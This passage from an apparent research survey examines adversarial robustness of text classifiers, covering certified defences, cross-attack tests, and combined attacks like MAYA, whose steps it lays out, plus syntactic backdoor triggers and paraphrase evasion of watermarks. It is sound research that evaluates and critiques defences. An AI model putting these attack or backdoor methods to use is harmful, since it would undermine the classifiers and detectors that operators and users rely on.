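Here 𝓔(V)^l contains the vectors of all sequences of l words from the vocabulary V, and Ball_ε(x) contains everything within a distance ε of x. The exponent l fixes the length. A model can be robust in this sense around "the movie was good", and so handle "the film was nice", but the definition does not cover "an enjoyable thriller", which has three words instead of four.

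Their alternative starts from a linguistic rule R, which takes a text s and a task T and produces a set of new texts S′. The rule may add, remove, replace or reorder words. An idealised judge, the oracle, must accept the original and all the new texts as proper inputs to the task. A model has local semantic robustness to R at s, with tolerance τ, if

E_{s′ ∼ S′}[p′] ≥ p − τ.

Here, p is the model's performance on the task, scaled from 0 (random guessing) to 1 (perfect accuracy), and p′ is its performance on the new texts. The left-hand side is the average over those texts. If the condition holds throughout a test set, the model has global semantic robustness to the rule.

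This definition can include syntactic rewrites, since a rule could turn active sentences into passives or move a final clause to the front. It can also include changes that reverse the correct label, such as La Malfa and Kwiatkowska's shallow negation rule, which turns "the movie was good" into "the movie was not good" or "a bad film". Under this definition, a robust model must change its answer when the label reverses, whereas discrete robustness always requires the same answer.

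The new definition allows more kinds of changes but is a weaker requirement, because a model only has to do well on average. If p = 0.90 and τ = 0.10, a model passes with an average of 0.80, even if it always fails on one type of sentence that an attacker could pick out. The average rules out every failure only when p = 1 and τ = 0. Anyone testing a model against an attacker should therefore also report how often it withstands the worst rewrite of each text.

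The definition is also harder to apply. A computer can check whether a word is on a synonym list, but the oracle has to understand the text. Either people must judge the text, or researchers must build sentences from templates with known labels, as La Malfa and Kwiatkowska did for their experiments. The definition doesn't supply a certificate either, because it provides no box of word vectors or fixed set of random replacements from which to calculate one.

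### Certificates for moved, added and deleted words

Text-CRS applies the mathematics of smoothing to a wider set of perturbations. Zhang and colleagues represent a text as two matrices, one for the word vectors and one for their positions. Substitution changes the first matrix, reordering changes the second, and insertion and deletion change both. Each operation has its own kind of random noise and its own radius, the largest change the certificate covers.

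For reordering, the noise shuffles words within groups. If p_A is the probability of the most common label over the shuffled copies and p_B that of the runner-up, the certificate covers every reordering in which the words move by a total of at most

RAD_R = λ(p_A − p_B)

positions, where λ grows with the size of the groups. In the rewrite about the child, the first four words each move five places to the right and the other five move four places to the left, which makes 4 × 5 + 5 × 4 = 40. With λ = 50, p_A = 0.95 and p_B = 0.05, the radius is 45, which is enough. The radius can't exceed λ, so groups of only nine words would be too small. But classifiers often pad short texts with blanks to a fixed length, which leaves room for larger groups.

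If the noise shuffles the entire text, two texts with the same words in different orders produce the same distribution of shuffled copies, so the smoothed classifier must give them the same label. This makes it something like a bag-of-words model, which does little harm in topic and sentiment classification, the tasks Zhang and colleagues chose. On IMDB with BERT, certified accuracy for reordering was 91.8% at the highest noise setting, close to the 91.5% that an ordinary BERT achieved on unaltered reviews. Entailment would be a harder test, because the answer can depend on who did what to whom.

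The change from "a" to "the" still needs cover. Zhang and colleagues' method for insertion combines shuffling with Gaussian noise on the word vectors, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. It certifies any change to the vectors smaller than

RAD_I = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. A text may change in both order and vocabulary as long as each change is within its own radius. In principle, this method can therefore certify the whole rewrite, and even a passive.

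In practice, the guarantees still don't cover free paraphrase. Turning the review about the clumsy ending into "The actors do their best, but the film falls apart in its clumsy last scenes" removes seven words and introduces eleven, and the certified radii are much smaller than that. Zhang and colleagues estimate that with an insertion radius of 2, BERT would withstand about 53% of insertions chosen from the five nearest words and 11% of those chosen from the fifty nearest. Their example deletion radius of 2 covers the loss of up to two words. Their main figures for certified accuracy don't require a minimum radius, and the share of certified texts falls as the required radius grows.

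Larger radii would create a different problem, because a small edit can reverse the meaning. A certificate for deleting one word from "the film is not good" would guarantee the same label for "the film is good", so a classifier that labels both sentences correctly can't be certified for that deletion. To cover paraphrases without also covering reversals, a perturbation set has to depend on meaning, which an edit count doesn't measure. Zhang and colleagues exclude sentence-level attacks, saying they tend to change the meaning, but expect their theorems to extend to attacks made up of similar operations.

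### Substitution certificates from 2025 and 2026

Two more recent methods keep the original substitution set. Bouri and Saoud limit how strongly a model's outputs can react to its inputs. Their growth bound matrix M contains an upper limit M_ij on the size of the derivative of output i with respect to input number j. If the inputs change by δ_j, output i changes by at most

Σ_j M_ij |δ_j|.

Bouri and Saoud define the texts they want to protect as B(x), the set of texts with either the original word or a synonym at every position. Training adds the sum of all the entries of M to the loss, so the model learns to react less to changes in its input. The inequality would also hold for the nine-word rewrite, but every word vector would change to that of an unrelated word, and the bound would almost certainly be too wide to determine the label.

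Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, add limits T_ijk on the second derivatives, which describe how quickly the model's sensitivity itself changes. Their bound is

Σ_j M_ij |δ_j| + ½ Σ_{j,k} T_ijk |δ_j| |δ_k|.

This can't give tighter certificates for a given model, although they say it does. M already limits the derivative everywhere, so the first sum is a valid bound on its own, and adding the second only makes the bound larger. Any benefit must come from training, where the penalty on T might produce a smoother model.

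Both papers' headline figures for "certified robust accuracy" measure accuracy under attack rather than the number of certificates. Bouri and Saoud's 84.3% on IMDB is the accuracy that remained under PSO, an attack that searches for combinations of substitutions. Bouri and colleagues report 90.7% under the same attack on Yahoo! Answers, a set of questions in ten topics, and compare it with 67.3% for the older growth bound matrix method. However, the 90.7% counts only texts that the classifier had labelled correctly before the attack, which were 63.3% of the total. Over all texts, its accuracy under attack was about 57%. The 67.3% appears to include all texts already. The growth bound matrix method had an initial accuracy of 72.8%, so it kept about 92% of its correct answers. The reported lead of 23.4 points therefore disappears when both methods are measured the same way.

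Both papers list the fixed length of the text as a limitation and name word deletion as a goal for future work.

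## Testing word-level defences against rewritten sentences

Only an experiment can show how well a word-level defence handles rewritten sentences, which lie outside its perturbation set.

### The design of a cross-attack test

The experiment needs two versions of one model, identical except that only one has the defence. The tester attacks both with word substitutions and then with syntactic rewrites, starting from the same texts each time. If S is the attack success rate, the defence's protection against an attack is

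P = 1 − S_defended / S_undefended.

P is 1 if the defence stops every attack, 0 if it makes no difference, and negative if it makes the model more vulnerable. The tester calculates P once for substitution and once for rewriting. A P of 0.8 for substitution and 0.2 for rewriting would mean that the defence works mainly against the attack it was built for, while equal values would mean that the protection carries over in full. The comparison requires results from the undefended model, because a model that withstands 60% of rewrites with the defence might withstand just as many without it.

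The attack also has to search against each version separately, because rewrites that fooled the undefended model exploit that model's weaknesses, and the defended one may have others. People should then label the successful examples from all four combinations, because a search against a stronger model has to try more rewrites and may return more invalid ones. At least one set of rewrites should change only the structure, as Kostić and colleagues' method does. A free paraphrase also replaces words, so a word-level defence might stop it without handling new structures any better. The tester also needs both versions' accuracy on unaltered texts, in case the defence resists attacks by favouring one label.

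None of the studies below meets all these conditions. The closest is a 2025 comparison of detectors for machine-written text.

### Defended detectors of machine-written text

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Iron Sharpens Iron*, attacked a detector that classifies text as human-written or machine-written. They built it on XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual model related to BERT, and tested it with and without various defences. The table gives the success rates of TextFooler and paraphrasing attacks, and the protection P calculated from them.

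| Defence | Method | TextFooler | Paraphrasing | P, TextFooler | P, paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.3% | 70.6% | – | – |
| Text-RS | Smoothing against word substitution | 19.6% | 59.6% | 0.73 | 0.16 |
| RanMask | Hiding random words | 17.4% | 40.2% | 0.76 | 0.43 |
| CERT-ED | Deleting random words | 11.1% | 32.1% | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| Text-CRS | Smoothing against substitution, reordering, insertion and deletion | 23.0% | 26.7% | 0.68 | 0.62 |
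| Paraphrase training | Training on paraphrased texts | 70.0% | 6.3% | 0.03 | 0.91 |
| RADAR | Training against a paraphraser | 14.5% | 2.1% | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| GREATER-D | Training against word replacements | 6.1% | 3.5% | 0.92 | 0.95 |

Text-RS stopped nearly three quarters of TextFooler's otherwise successful attacks but less than a sixth of the paraphraser's. RanMask and CERT-ED showed a smaller gap in the same direction, while Text-CRS, which also covers changes of order and length, protected about equally against both. Training on paraphrases stopped most paraphrasing attacks but almost none of TextFooler's, so a detector can become more robust to one kind of attack with little gain against the other.

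GREATER-D is the main evidence that a word-level defence can also resist rewritten sentences. During its training, an adversary finds the words that most affect the detector's output and replaces them with a language model's suggestions, and the detector is trained on the results. The adversary never restructures a sentence, yet the detector resisted paraphrasing almost completely. Even with the weakest adversary the researchers tried, paraphrasing succeeded only 10.8% of the time. On seven other base models, GREATER-D lowered the success rate of paraphrasing every time, to as little as 1.7% on one, but the rate was still 35.6% and 43.4% on the two smallest. CERT-ED raised the rate on two of the seven.

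This result may be partly due to the direction of the attacks. They alter only machine-written texts, so a detector could resist all of them by favouring the label "machine-written". Success rates alone can't distinguish this bias from real robustness. The bias wouldn't worsen the results in the table, but it would lead to more false accusations against human writers.

TextFooler used an average of 691 queries against the undefended detector, while the paraphraser got no feedback from it. A paraphraser that searched for failures would probably have beaten the defences more often. Success also depended on the rewriting method. Against the same undefended detector, blind back-translation succeeded only 2.4% of the time and another method 36.5%, so a test that used only back-translation would have included almost no successful attacks for a defence to prevent.

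Validity is easier to establish in machine-text detection than in most tasks, because a text that a machine has paraphrased is still machine-written. But a detector relies on style, which any paraphrase changes, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to sentiment or entailment, where a model should rely on the meaning that a valid paraphrase keeps.

### *Adversarial GLUE* by type of attack

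*Adversarial GLUE* covers those tasks, and people checked the labels of its word-level and syntactic examples. Wang and colleagues tested six ordinary models and four versions of BERT and RoBERTa trained for robustness. FreeLB trains a model on altered word vectors, SMART penalises a model if its output changes when its word vectors change slightly, and InfoBERT trains a model to ignore noisy details of the input. All three might make a model less sensitive to changes in wording, though none uses a synonym list.

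The table shows accuracy averaged over the tasks. The word-substitution column is the mean of the benchmark's three word-substitution categories, which take their substitutes from word vectors, BERT and a dictionary of word meanings.

| Model | Word substitution | Typos | Mixed word-level | Syntactic | Added distractions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 44.4% | 32.0% | 33.9% | 44.9% | 24.2% |
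| ELECTRA | 45.8% | 45.1% | 47.3% | 43.5% | 33.3% |
| RoBERTa | 55.6% | 57.2% | 55.9% | 50.5% | 41.9% |
| T5 | 61.5% | 67.9% | 58.5% | 50.5% | 42.2% |
| ALBERT | 70.2% | 67.6% | 59.5% | 63.8% | 49.1% |
| DeBERTa | 66.1% | 74.9% | 62.5% | 57.4% | 47.2% |
| BERT with SMART | 44.4% | 31.0% | 30.8% | 40.7% | 16.6% |
| RoBERTa with SMART | 63.6% | 58.0% | 61.4% | 55.3% | 40.1% |
| RoBERTa with FreeLB | 52.0% | 53.2% | 52.2% | 50.8% | 37.7% |
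| RoBERTa with InfoBERT | 55.3% | 55.8% | 55.5% | 44.6% | 31.5% |

Subtracting each ordinary model's score from that of its robustly trained version gives the effect of the training, in percentage points:

| Robust training | Word substitution | Syntactic | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMART on BERT | +0.1 | −4.1 | 4.2 |
| SMART on RoBERTa | +8.0 | +4.8 | 3.1 |
| InfoBERT on RoBERTa | −0.3 | −5.9 | 5.6 |
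| FreeLB on RoBERTa | −3.6 | +0.3 | −3.9 |

In three of the four comparisons, robust training did less for syntactic examples than for word substitution, by 3 to 6 points. In the fourth, which tested FreeLB, it did more for syntactic examples, by about 4 points. On average, the training raised scores by 1.0 point on word substitution and lowered them by 1.2 points on syntactic examples. Including typos and mixed word-level attacks reduces this gap from 2.3 points to 1.5.

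Such small differences could easily be chance. The syntactic score averages five tasks, two of which have only 37 and 48 syntactic examples, so sampling error alone is about 2.5 points for each model. Judging by how many examples survived filtering, about half of those in the syntactic category come from T3, which changes words but keeps the sentence structure. The scores would therefore understate any weakness on restructured sentences.

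The more reliable finding is that this training helped little. Wang and colleagues generated the examples by attacking ordinary BERT and RoBERTa models, which should have given the robustly trained versions an advantage. Only RoBERTa trained with SMART improved clearly on both kinds of attack. The choice of base model made a bigger difference. ALBERT, with no special training, beat every robustly trained model by at least 8 points on syntactic examples.

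### Negation, mixed sentiment and sarcasm

La Malfa and Kwiatkowska approached the question from another direction. They asked whether a model trained to withstand small changes to its word vectors also understands constructions that people handle easily. They chose three:

- shallow negation, as in a film that is "not very boring";
- mixed sentiment, such as praise for the acting in a film the reviewer dislikes;
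- sarcasm, such as a request to throw the film into the ocean.

To make test sentences, they wrote templates with known labels and filled the gaps with different adjectives, genres and actors' names. They also used sentences with the same three features from a collection by Barnes, Øvrelid and Velldal (2019).

All the models learned to classify sentiment from SST-2 film reviews. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska trained the robust versions using interval bound propagation, with boxes that extend ε = 0.001 or ε = 0.01 above and below each number in a word's vector. They used two kinds of small network, fully connected networks and CNNs, and trained 20 of each. The table gives average accuracy on the templates and then on the collected sentences. With two labels, guessing would score about 50%.

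| Construction | Network | Ordinary | Robust, ε = 0.001 | Robust, ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | Fully connected | 40.3% / 63.0% | 38.5% / 64.6% | 42.5% / 61.5% |
| Negation | CNN | 37.5% / 45.5% | 49.5% / 50.8% | 47.2% / 43.2% |
| Mixed sentiment | Fully connected | 47.1% / 69.8% | 29.2% / 72.1% | 28.2% / 70.7% |
| Mixed sentiment | CNN | 47.6% / 55.1% | 54.0% / 45.9% | 44.9% / 55.1% |
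| Sarcasm | Fully connected | 51.4% / 71.3% | 43.3% / 55.8% | 44.1% / 52.2% |
| Sarcasm | CNN | 48.0% / 30.7% | 63.5% / 57.8% | 16.5% / 15.9% |

Robust training did not improve performance across the board. It significantly helped the CNNs on negation templates, but only to the level of guessing. It significantly hurt the fully connected networks on mixed-sentiment templates and on the collected sarcastic sentences. Some of the other differences mean little. For example, the 63.5% for CNNs on sarcasm has a standard deviation of almost 40 points across the 20 networks.

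The experiment supports a narrower claim than La Malfa and Kwiatkowska's conclusion that classical robustness does not extend to linguistic rules. The ordinary networks were already close to guessing on the templates, so a defence had little ability to protect. The robust training was also weak, because it covered a box extending only 0.01 from each word. The whole vocabulary spans a distance of about 3.17, so such a box may not contain any of the word's synonyms. The test sentences were not rewrites of sentences that the networks got right, so they test whether a network handles negation rather than whether its answer changes when someone rewords a review.

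Training on the constructions themselves helped some networks. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska took sentences with each construction from the Barnes collection, added them to the film reviews at 750 times their normal weight, and tested the retrained networks on the templates. This time they included LSTMs and networks based on self-attention, the mechanism BERT uses to relate words to one another.

| Construction | Fully connected | CNN | LSTM | Self-attention |
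|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 40.3% → 40.6% | 40.3% → 42.5% | 47.7% → 63.9% | 47.9% → 59.5% |
| Mixed sentiment | 47.1% → 49.1% | 49.9% → 52.7% | 51.1% → 63.6% | 54.9% → 56.2% |
| Sarcasm | 51.4% → 53.0% | 46.8% → 46.8% | 55.8% → 48.1% | 52.4% → 62.4% |

The LSTMs and self-attention networks improved by 10 to 16 points in four of their six tests, but the LSTMs got worse at sarcasm. The other two kinds of network learned almost nothing. The results were also sensitive to the amount of extra training, as a weight of 500 had no effect and 1,000 or more did harm. In a separate test with 30 networks, training on negation raised accuracy on unseen negated sentences from 49.2% to 54.9% but lowered accuracy on ordinary reviews from 90.4% to 88.4%.

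BERT did much better without any such training. After ordinary training on the film reviews, it scored 79.3% on the negation templates, 69.7% on mixed sentiment and about 84.5% on sarcasm. On ordinary reviews, though, it was about 90% accurate, the same as the small networks. A much deeper LSTM also scored 90% on ordinary reviews but only 57.9% on negation. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska suspect that BERT's advantage comes mainly from its earlier training on large amounts of text, and less from its depth or use of attention.

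### Other recent tests

Two studies in languages other than English also attacked defended models with both substitutions and paraphrases. In *destroR*, Ahmed, Shareen and colleagues (2025) adversarially trained five models for sentiment analysis in Bangla. After training on paraphrases alone, the models failed on 16.4% of new paraphrases, 33.5% of TextFooler's examples and 56.2% of those from BAE, which replaces words with BERT's suggestions. Training on every type of attack in the study lowered these rates only slightly, to 14.1%, 30.9% and 51.7%. Ahmed and colleagues infer that training against one attack also protects against others, but they had not yet run the same tests on the undefended models, so the figures can't show how much any of the training helped. They also trained no models on substitutions alone and did not have people check that the examples were valid.

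In *Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness in Arabic Language Models*, Alajmi, Salman and Ahmad (2026) tested five sentiment classifiers before and after adversarial training. Average accuracy rose from 18% to 58% on paraphrases, and from 62% to 81% on texts with word substitutes from an Arabic version of BERT. The study doesn't separate the effect of training on word changes from that of training on paraphrases, so the apparently strong protection against rewriting can't be attributed to word-level training alone.

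The starting figure of 18% is also suspicious. The classifiers choose between two labels, so random guessing should be right about half the time. All five classifiers scored between 11% and 28% on the same paraphrases, which suggests that many of the paraphrases no longer fitted their original label, or that they were not a representative sample. Alajmi and colleagues produced them with a summarising model, and their example leaves out the original's statement that a friend comforts you. The paraphrases' average cosine similarity to the originals was only 0.39.

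*Adversarial GLUE* includes added sentences as well as rewritten ones, and defences against word changes may not protect against added sentences either. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) examines models that rate search results or chatbot answers. Training on swapped words or altered word vectors did not reliably help these models resist inserted text, and stronger training sometimes coincided with worse results. Training on paraphrases had weak, inconsistent effects and could make search-ranking models easier to manipulate through word changes.

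### Backdoors and watermarks

The same gap between words and structure appears in two neighbouring fields. A backdoor is a weakness that an attacker plants by tampering with a model's training data. The model behaves normally until an input contains a trigger, and then it gives the answer the attacker chose. Early triggers were odd strings of letters. A filter called ONION finds them by removing each word in turn and checking whether a language model then predicts the remaining words much better.

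Defences that look for out-of-place words fail when the trigger is a sentence pattern, such as an opening "when" clause. In *Defense Against Syntactic Textual Backdoor Attacks with Token Substitution*, Li, He and colleagues (2024) instead keep the sentence structure and replace the meaningful words with words typical of a different label. A normal classifier should change its answer, so one that doesn't is probably responding to the structure.

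Watermarks are hidden signals that identify machine-written text. Most make a model favour certain words. *SLAM* (Harel-Canada and Sahai, 2026) instead steers the model towards certain sentence structures, such as the passive or a particular order of clauses. In tests on two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model, the detector still recognised every text after synonym substitution, word deletion or sentence reordering. After a paraphraser had restructured the sentences, it recognised only 12% of texts from one model and 10% from the other. KGW, a watermark based on word choice, survived the same paraphraser in 56% and 64% of texts.

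In these two cases the signal is in the structure by design. A sentiment classifier may rely on structure much less, so the parallels don't predict how often it will fail. They do show that a system can resist word edits perfectly and still have almost no resistance to restructuring.

### Can a grammar checker stop the attack?

Bouri and Saoud regard synonym substitution as the main threat. Citing two works from 2019, they argue that spelling and grammar checkers already resist sentence-level attacks, which often break grammar rules.

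The argument is somewhat convincing for older paraphrasers such as SCPN, which often made grammatical errors. But most of SCPN's filtered rewrites were grammatical and faithful, so even a perfect checker would let them through. Chiang and Lee's test of LanguageTool also showed that real checkers are far from perfect.

Grammar errors are also a poor guide to whether someone has restructured a sentence. A correct passive contains none, and neither does a sentence with its "although" clause moved to the front. When Harel-Canada and Sahai steered the smaller Gemma model towards particular structures, LanguageTool found 1.33 errors per 100 words, compared with 1.39 in the model's ordinary text. For the larger model, the rate rose only from 1.31 to 1.55.

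A tester can measure what a checker contributes by counting how many of an attack's successful examples pass it and how many genuine texts it wrongly rejects. Many genuine reviews and posts contain mistakes, so a strict checker would also block ordinary users. An attacker can also run the checker and submit only rewrites that pass, or train a paraphraser to produce rewrites that pass, as Roth and colleagues did.

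## Measuring robustness under combined attacks

The experiments so far applied either substitutions or rewrites to each text. An attacker can do both to the same text, for example by moving the "although" clause of a review to the front and then changing "film" to "movie". A tester can't infer how often the combination would work from the success rates of the two attacks run separately.

### Three ways to add up two attacks

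Suppose that a classifier labels 100 texts correctly. Word substitution breaks 20 of them and rewriting breaks 40, with 10 texts in both groups. A tester can sum this up in three ways:

| Figure | What counts as broken | Broken | Still correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over attacks | The mean of the two separate counts | (20 + 40) / 2 = 30 | 70 |
| Worst case over separate attacks | A text that at least one attack breaks | 20 + 40 − 10 = 50 | 50 |
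| Combined attack | A text that some mixture of rewriting and substitution breaks | 50 or more | 50 or fewer |

The average applies to an attacker who picks one of the two attacks at random. An attacker who can try both and keep whichever works will break 50 texts. *Adversarial Attack Generation Empowered by Min-Max Optimization* (2019), a study of image classifiers, reports both the accuracy averaged over all types of attack and the accuracy under the strongest attack on each example.

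Success rates alone don't determine the worst case, because it also depends on how many texts both attacks break. If two attacks succeed on 20% and 40% of texts, together they could break anywhere from 40% to 60%. The 2025 comparison of machine-text detectors has the same problem. TextFooler and paraphrasing succeeded against CERT-ED 11.1% and 32.1% of the time, an average of 21.6%, and against Text-CRS 23.0% and 26.7% of the time, an average of 24.9%. CERT-ED has the slightly lower average, but either detector could be safer in the worst case, which lies between 32.1% and 43.2% for CERT-ED and between 26.7% and 49.7% for Text-CRS. Testers can avoid this uncertainty by publishing the results for each text.

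A combined attack can break texts that survive both separate attacks, because two changes that are too weak alone may be strong enough together. Suppose a classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.90, or odds of 9 to 1. A rewrite divides the odds by 6, which lowers the probability to 0.60, and a synonym swap divides them by 3, which lowers it to 0.75. Neither changes the label. If the effects multiply, together they lower the odds to 1 to 2 and the probability to 0.33, and the classifier mislabels the text.

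The combined attack also has many more texts to choose from. If R(x) contains a text x and its valid rewrites, and B(x′) contains the synonym versions of x′, the combined perturbation set is

C(x) = ⋃ B(x′) over all x′ in R(x).

With ten rewrites and 64 synonym versions of each text, separate attacks cover 64 + 10 = 74 texts, while C(x) contains 11 × 64 = 704. Since C(x) includes all 74, a classifier's true accuracy over C(x) can't be higher than its worst case over the two smaller sets. Its measured accuracy can be higher, because a search through the larger set may run out of queries or start from a rewrite that yields no successful attack. The tester should therefore run the synonym, rewrite and combined searches, and count a text as broken if any of them succeeds.

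Experiments on images give good evidence that the distinction matters in practice. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) trained image classifiers to withstand either small changes to pixel values or small rotations and shifts, then attacked them with mixtures of the two. The two kinds of change shared a budget, so an attack that used a fraction β of it on geometry could rotate the image by up to 30β degrees and shift it by up to 3β pixels, but could use only a fraction 1 − β of the permitted change to pixel values. Even with this limit, resistance to each kind of change was not always enough to resist the mixture. Text has no obvious way to share a budget like this, because nobody knows how many synonym substitutions are equivalent to one change from active to passive voice. A combined attack on text can therefore usually make more changes than either separate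 attack, which can account for part of its success.

### Sentences first, then words

*Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* (2018) describes an early attack that paraphrases sentences and replaces words in the same text. The attacker first paraphrases sentences greedily, at each step keeping the paraphrase that moves the classifier furthest towards the wrong label. If the label hasn't changed when the attacker reaches the limit on sentence changes, they replace individual words, using the classifier's gradients to choose which ones. This second stage requires access to the model itself.

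Greedy search can miss good combinations, because the best first change need not belong to the best pair. The paper offers a partial answer. Let F(S) be the highest score for the wrong label that the attacker can reach by altering only the parts of the text in a set S. F is submodular if every further change has diminishing returns, so that

F(S ∪ {i}) − F(S) ≥ F(T ∪ {i}) − F(T)

whenever T contains all of S and i is outside T. For an F that is submodular and never falls as S grows, a greedy search reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best score possible with the same number of changes. The paper proves submodularity for simplified versions of some common text classifiers. The guarantee concerns the score, so it doesn't mean that the attack finds 63% of all adversarial examples. A search may reach most of the possible score and still stop just short of changing the label.

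In sentiment analysis, an attack that replaced up to 10% of the words succeeded on about 5% of reviews. Adding a sentence stage, in which the attacker first rewrote up to 60% of the sentences, raised the success rate to almost 60%.

That jump may come mostly from the paraphrases alone, or it may depend on combining them with word replacements. If paraphrasing alone breaks r% of the reviews, two separate attacks would break at most r + 5%, so a result near 60% demonstrates a gain from combining them only if r is below about 55. The paraphrases also introduce new vocabulary, so the joint attack changes far more than 10% of the words. To separate these effects, a tester would need a run with paraphrasing alone, the same number of queries for every run, and a count of all changed words, including those the paraphraser changed.

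The paper's comparison with earlier attacks also uses unequal budgets, but this time the word-only attacks have the larger one. They could replace up to 50% of the words, while the joint attack could replace up to 20% after rewriting. The joint attack generally did more damage, but against an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews, word replacement alone did as well or better. Sentence rewriting can therefore make up for a smaller word budget, but not against every classifier. The attacks also used different search methods, so even the results that favour the joint attack don't isolate the effect of sentence structure.

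### MAYA's choice between phrases and words

Instead of finishing one kind of change before starting the other, an attack can choose between them at every step. Chen, Su and Wei (2021), in *Multi-granularity Textual Adversarial Attack with Behavior Cloning*, built such an attack and called it MAYA. It relies on a parser to divide the text into constituents, which range from single words through phrases to the whole sentence, and then goes through the following steps:

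1. Paraphrase each constituent longer than a word, leaving the rest of the text alone. Reject versions that add grammatical errors, and prefer those closest in meaning to the original according to sentence embeddings.
2. Make a second group of candidates by hiding one word at a time.
3. Submit both groups to the classifier. If any paraphrase changes the label, return the most similar of these and stop.
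4. Otherwise, find the candidate that lowers the classifier's confidence most. If it has a hidden word, try ten replacements suggested by BERT, leaving out antonyms of the original word.
5. Stop if a replacement changes the label. If none does, keep the most damaging version, whether it has a new word or a new phrase, and return to step 1.

Changes accumulate from round to round, so one text can end up with a restructured clause and several new words. When a paraphrase and a word substitution would both succeed, MAYA favours the paraphrase, because filling in a hidden word takes extra queries.

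The table gives success rates against BERT for MAYA and two word-level attacks on film reviews (SST-2), entailment (MNLI) and news topics (AG News).

| Attack | SST-2 | MNLI | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 85.4% | 84.7% | 88.7% |
| BERT-Attack | 90.4% | 82.1% | 81.3% |
| MAYA | 98.8% | 91.7% | 93.1% |

MAYA needed an average of 71 to 203 queries, about as many as the other two. Its lead was smaller against other models. Chen and colleagues write that it beat every baseline throughout, but against an LSTM it only tied with TextFooler on entailment and scored slightly below BERT-Attack on film reviews (98.52% compared with 98.65%).

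A further test on film reviews comes closer to isolating the benefit of combining attacks. When MAYA only paraphrased phrases, it made BERT misclassify 51.9% of the reviews that BERT had originally classified correctly. BERT-Attack, which stands in for a words-only version of MAYA, succeeded on 90.4%, and the full MAYA attack succeeded on 98.8%. The worst case, which counts a review if either of the first two attacks succeeds, could be anywhere from 90.4% to 100%, depending on how much their successes overlap. If their failures were independent, 9.6% × 48.1% = 4.6% of reviews would resist both, and the worst case would be 95.4%. Reviews that resist one attack probably tend to resist the other, which would lower that figure. So MAYA probably gained a few points by making both kinds of change to the same review. The evidence is indirect, because BERT-Attack is a separate program with its own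 rules for choosing words.

MAYA is also less of a syntactic attack than its design suggests. By the paper's count, about two thirds of the constituents it altered in film reviews were single words, most often adjectives, nouns and verbs, and only about one in ten was a clause. When Chen and colleagues restricted MAYA to rewriting clauses, it succeeded 12.9% of the time. A classifier's accuracy under MAYA therefore depends mainly on how well it handles word substitutions, and less on how well it handles rephrasing.

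Combining attacks also gives the meaning more chances to change. In one of MAYA's examples, a sports report says a college basketball team hopes to redeem itself "when they welcome the Wolf Pack to Allen Fieldhouse". The altered version, in which the Wolf Pack "is welcomed to the semifinals", makes the clause passive and replaces the team's home arena with a stage of a tournament. The topic is still sport, so the example is valid for a topic classifier, but an entailment label could easily be wrong. If 80% of an attack's rewrites and 80% of its substitutions are valid, and the two kinds of error are independent, only 64% of texts with both changes will be valid.

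Chen and colleagues checked this by mixing 100 original film reviews with 100 adversarial ones and asking three people to label the sentiment of each. The majority label was correct for 88% of the originals and 84% of the adversarial texts, and the adversarial texts were rated only slightly less natural (3.96 out of 5, compared with 4.24). Lei and colleagues found a much lower rate on Yelp, where people judged that only 53.5% of MAYA's successful examples kept the original sentiment. Yelp reviews average 130 words, compared with about 21 in SST-2, and making BERT fail on them may take more changes. In one of MAYA's Yelp examples, a complaint that the food had got worse became the garbled claim that its quality "has really last year was a big one for the fall". MAYA succeeded on 97.0% of the Yelp reviews, but if only 53.5% of those successes kept the original sentiment, BERT genuinely failed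 on about 52% of the reviews.

MAYA remains largely effective when the attacker has little feedback. Chen and colleagues used a local copy of the target to train a second version that imitates MAYA's choices. It predicts which candidate will most affect the target's prediction without submitting them all, and it succeeded on 94.4% of film reviews with 18 queries instead of 71. An untrained copy of this version, choosing roughly at random, still succeeded on 74.2% with 31 queries, so most of the success comes from the supply of candidates and less from skill in choosing among them. A label-only version reached 94.9%. These figures are much higher than those for MAYA in Moraffah and Liu's tests of S2B2-Attack, partly because that study used only MAYA's sentence-level changes.

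### How defences fare against MAYA

Lei and colleagues found that TAVAT, a form of adversarial training that alters word vectors, did not protect BERT against the combined attack MAYA on Yelp reviews, although a word-level defence could have had some effect because many of MAYA's changes are to words. TAVAT reduced TextFooler's success rate from 94.5% to 64.2%, but MAYA's rose from 97.0% to 98.6%. P, the proportion of successful attacks that a defence prevents, was 0.32 for TextFooler and −0.02 for MAYA.

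TAVAT did force MAYA to change the text more, raising the average edit distance between an original and its adversarial version from 0.43 to 0.57, where 0 means no change. But restructuring can't fully explain TAVAT's failure, because CLARE, a word-level attack, still succeeded 92.5% of the time. CLARE can insert and merge words as well as replace them, so TAVAT may be weak against any attack with a wider choice of changes than TextFooler has.

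Hoang, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations*, tested AdvFooler, a defence that targets the attacker's search instead of the words. Attacks such as TextFooler and MAYA rank candidate changes by how much each lowers the score for the correct label, f_y(x) − f_y(x̃), where x̃ is the altered text. AdvFooler adds a little random noise inside the network each time it processes a text, and needs no training or synonym list. If one paraphrase lowers the score by 0.30 and another by 0.25, noise of about 0.1 in the scores can easily reverse their order, so the attacker keeps the weaker one. Hoang and colleagues set the noise so that accuracy on unaltered texts falls by no more than about one percentage point.

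They compared it with several other defences for BERT on AG News. These included defences introduced earlier and TMD, which moves the representation of a text closer to those of natural texts before classifying it. The table shows success rates for two word-level attacks and MAYA and, in brackets, the protection P calculated from them.

| Defence | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | MAYA |
|---|---|---|---|
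| None | 60.9% | 50.6% | 94.8% |
| FreeLB | 47.1% (0.23) | 44.9% (0.11) | 92.2% (0.03) |
| InfoBERT | 49.6% (0.19) | 40.6% (0.20) | 89.9% (0.05) |
| SAFER | 50.1% (0.18) | 45.0% (0.11) | 82.0% (0.14) |
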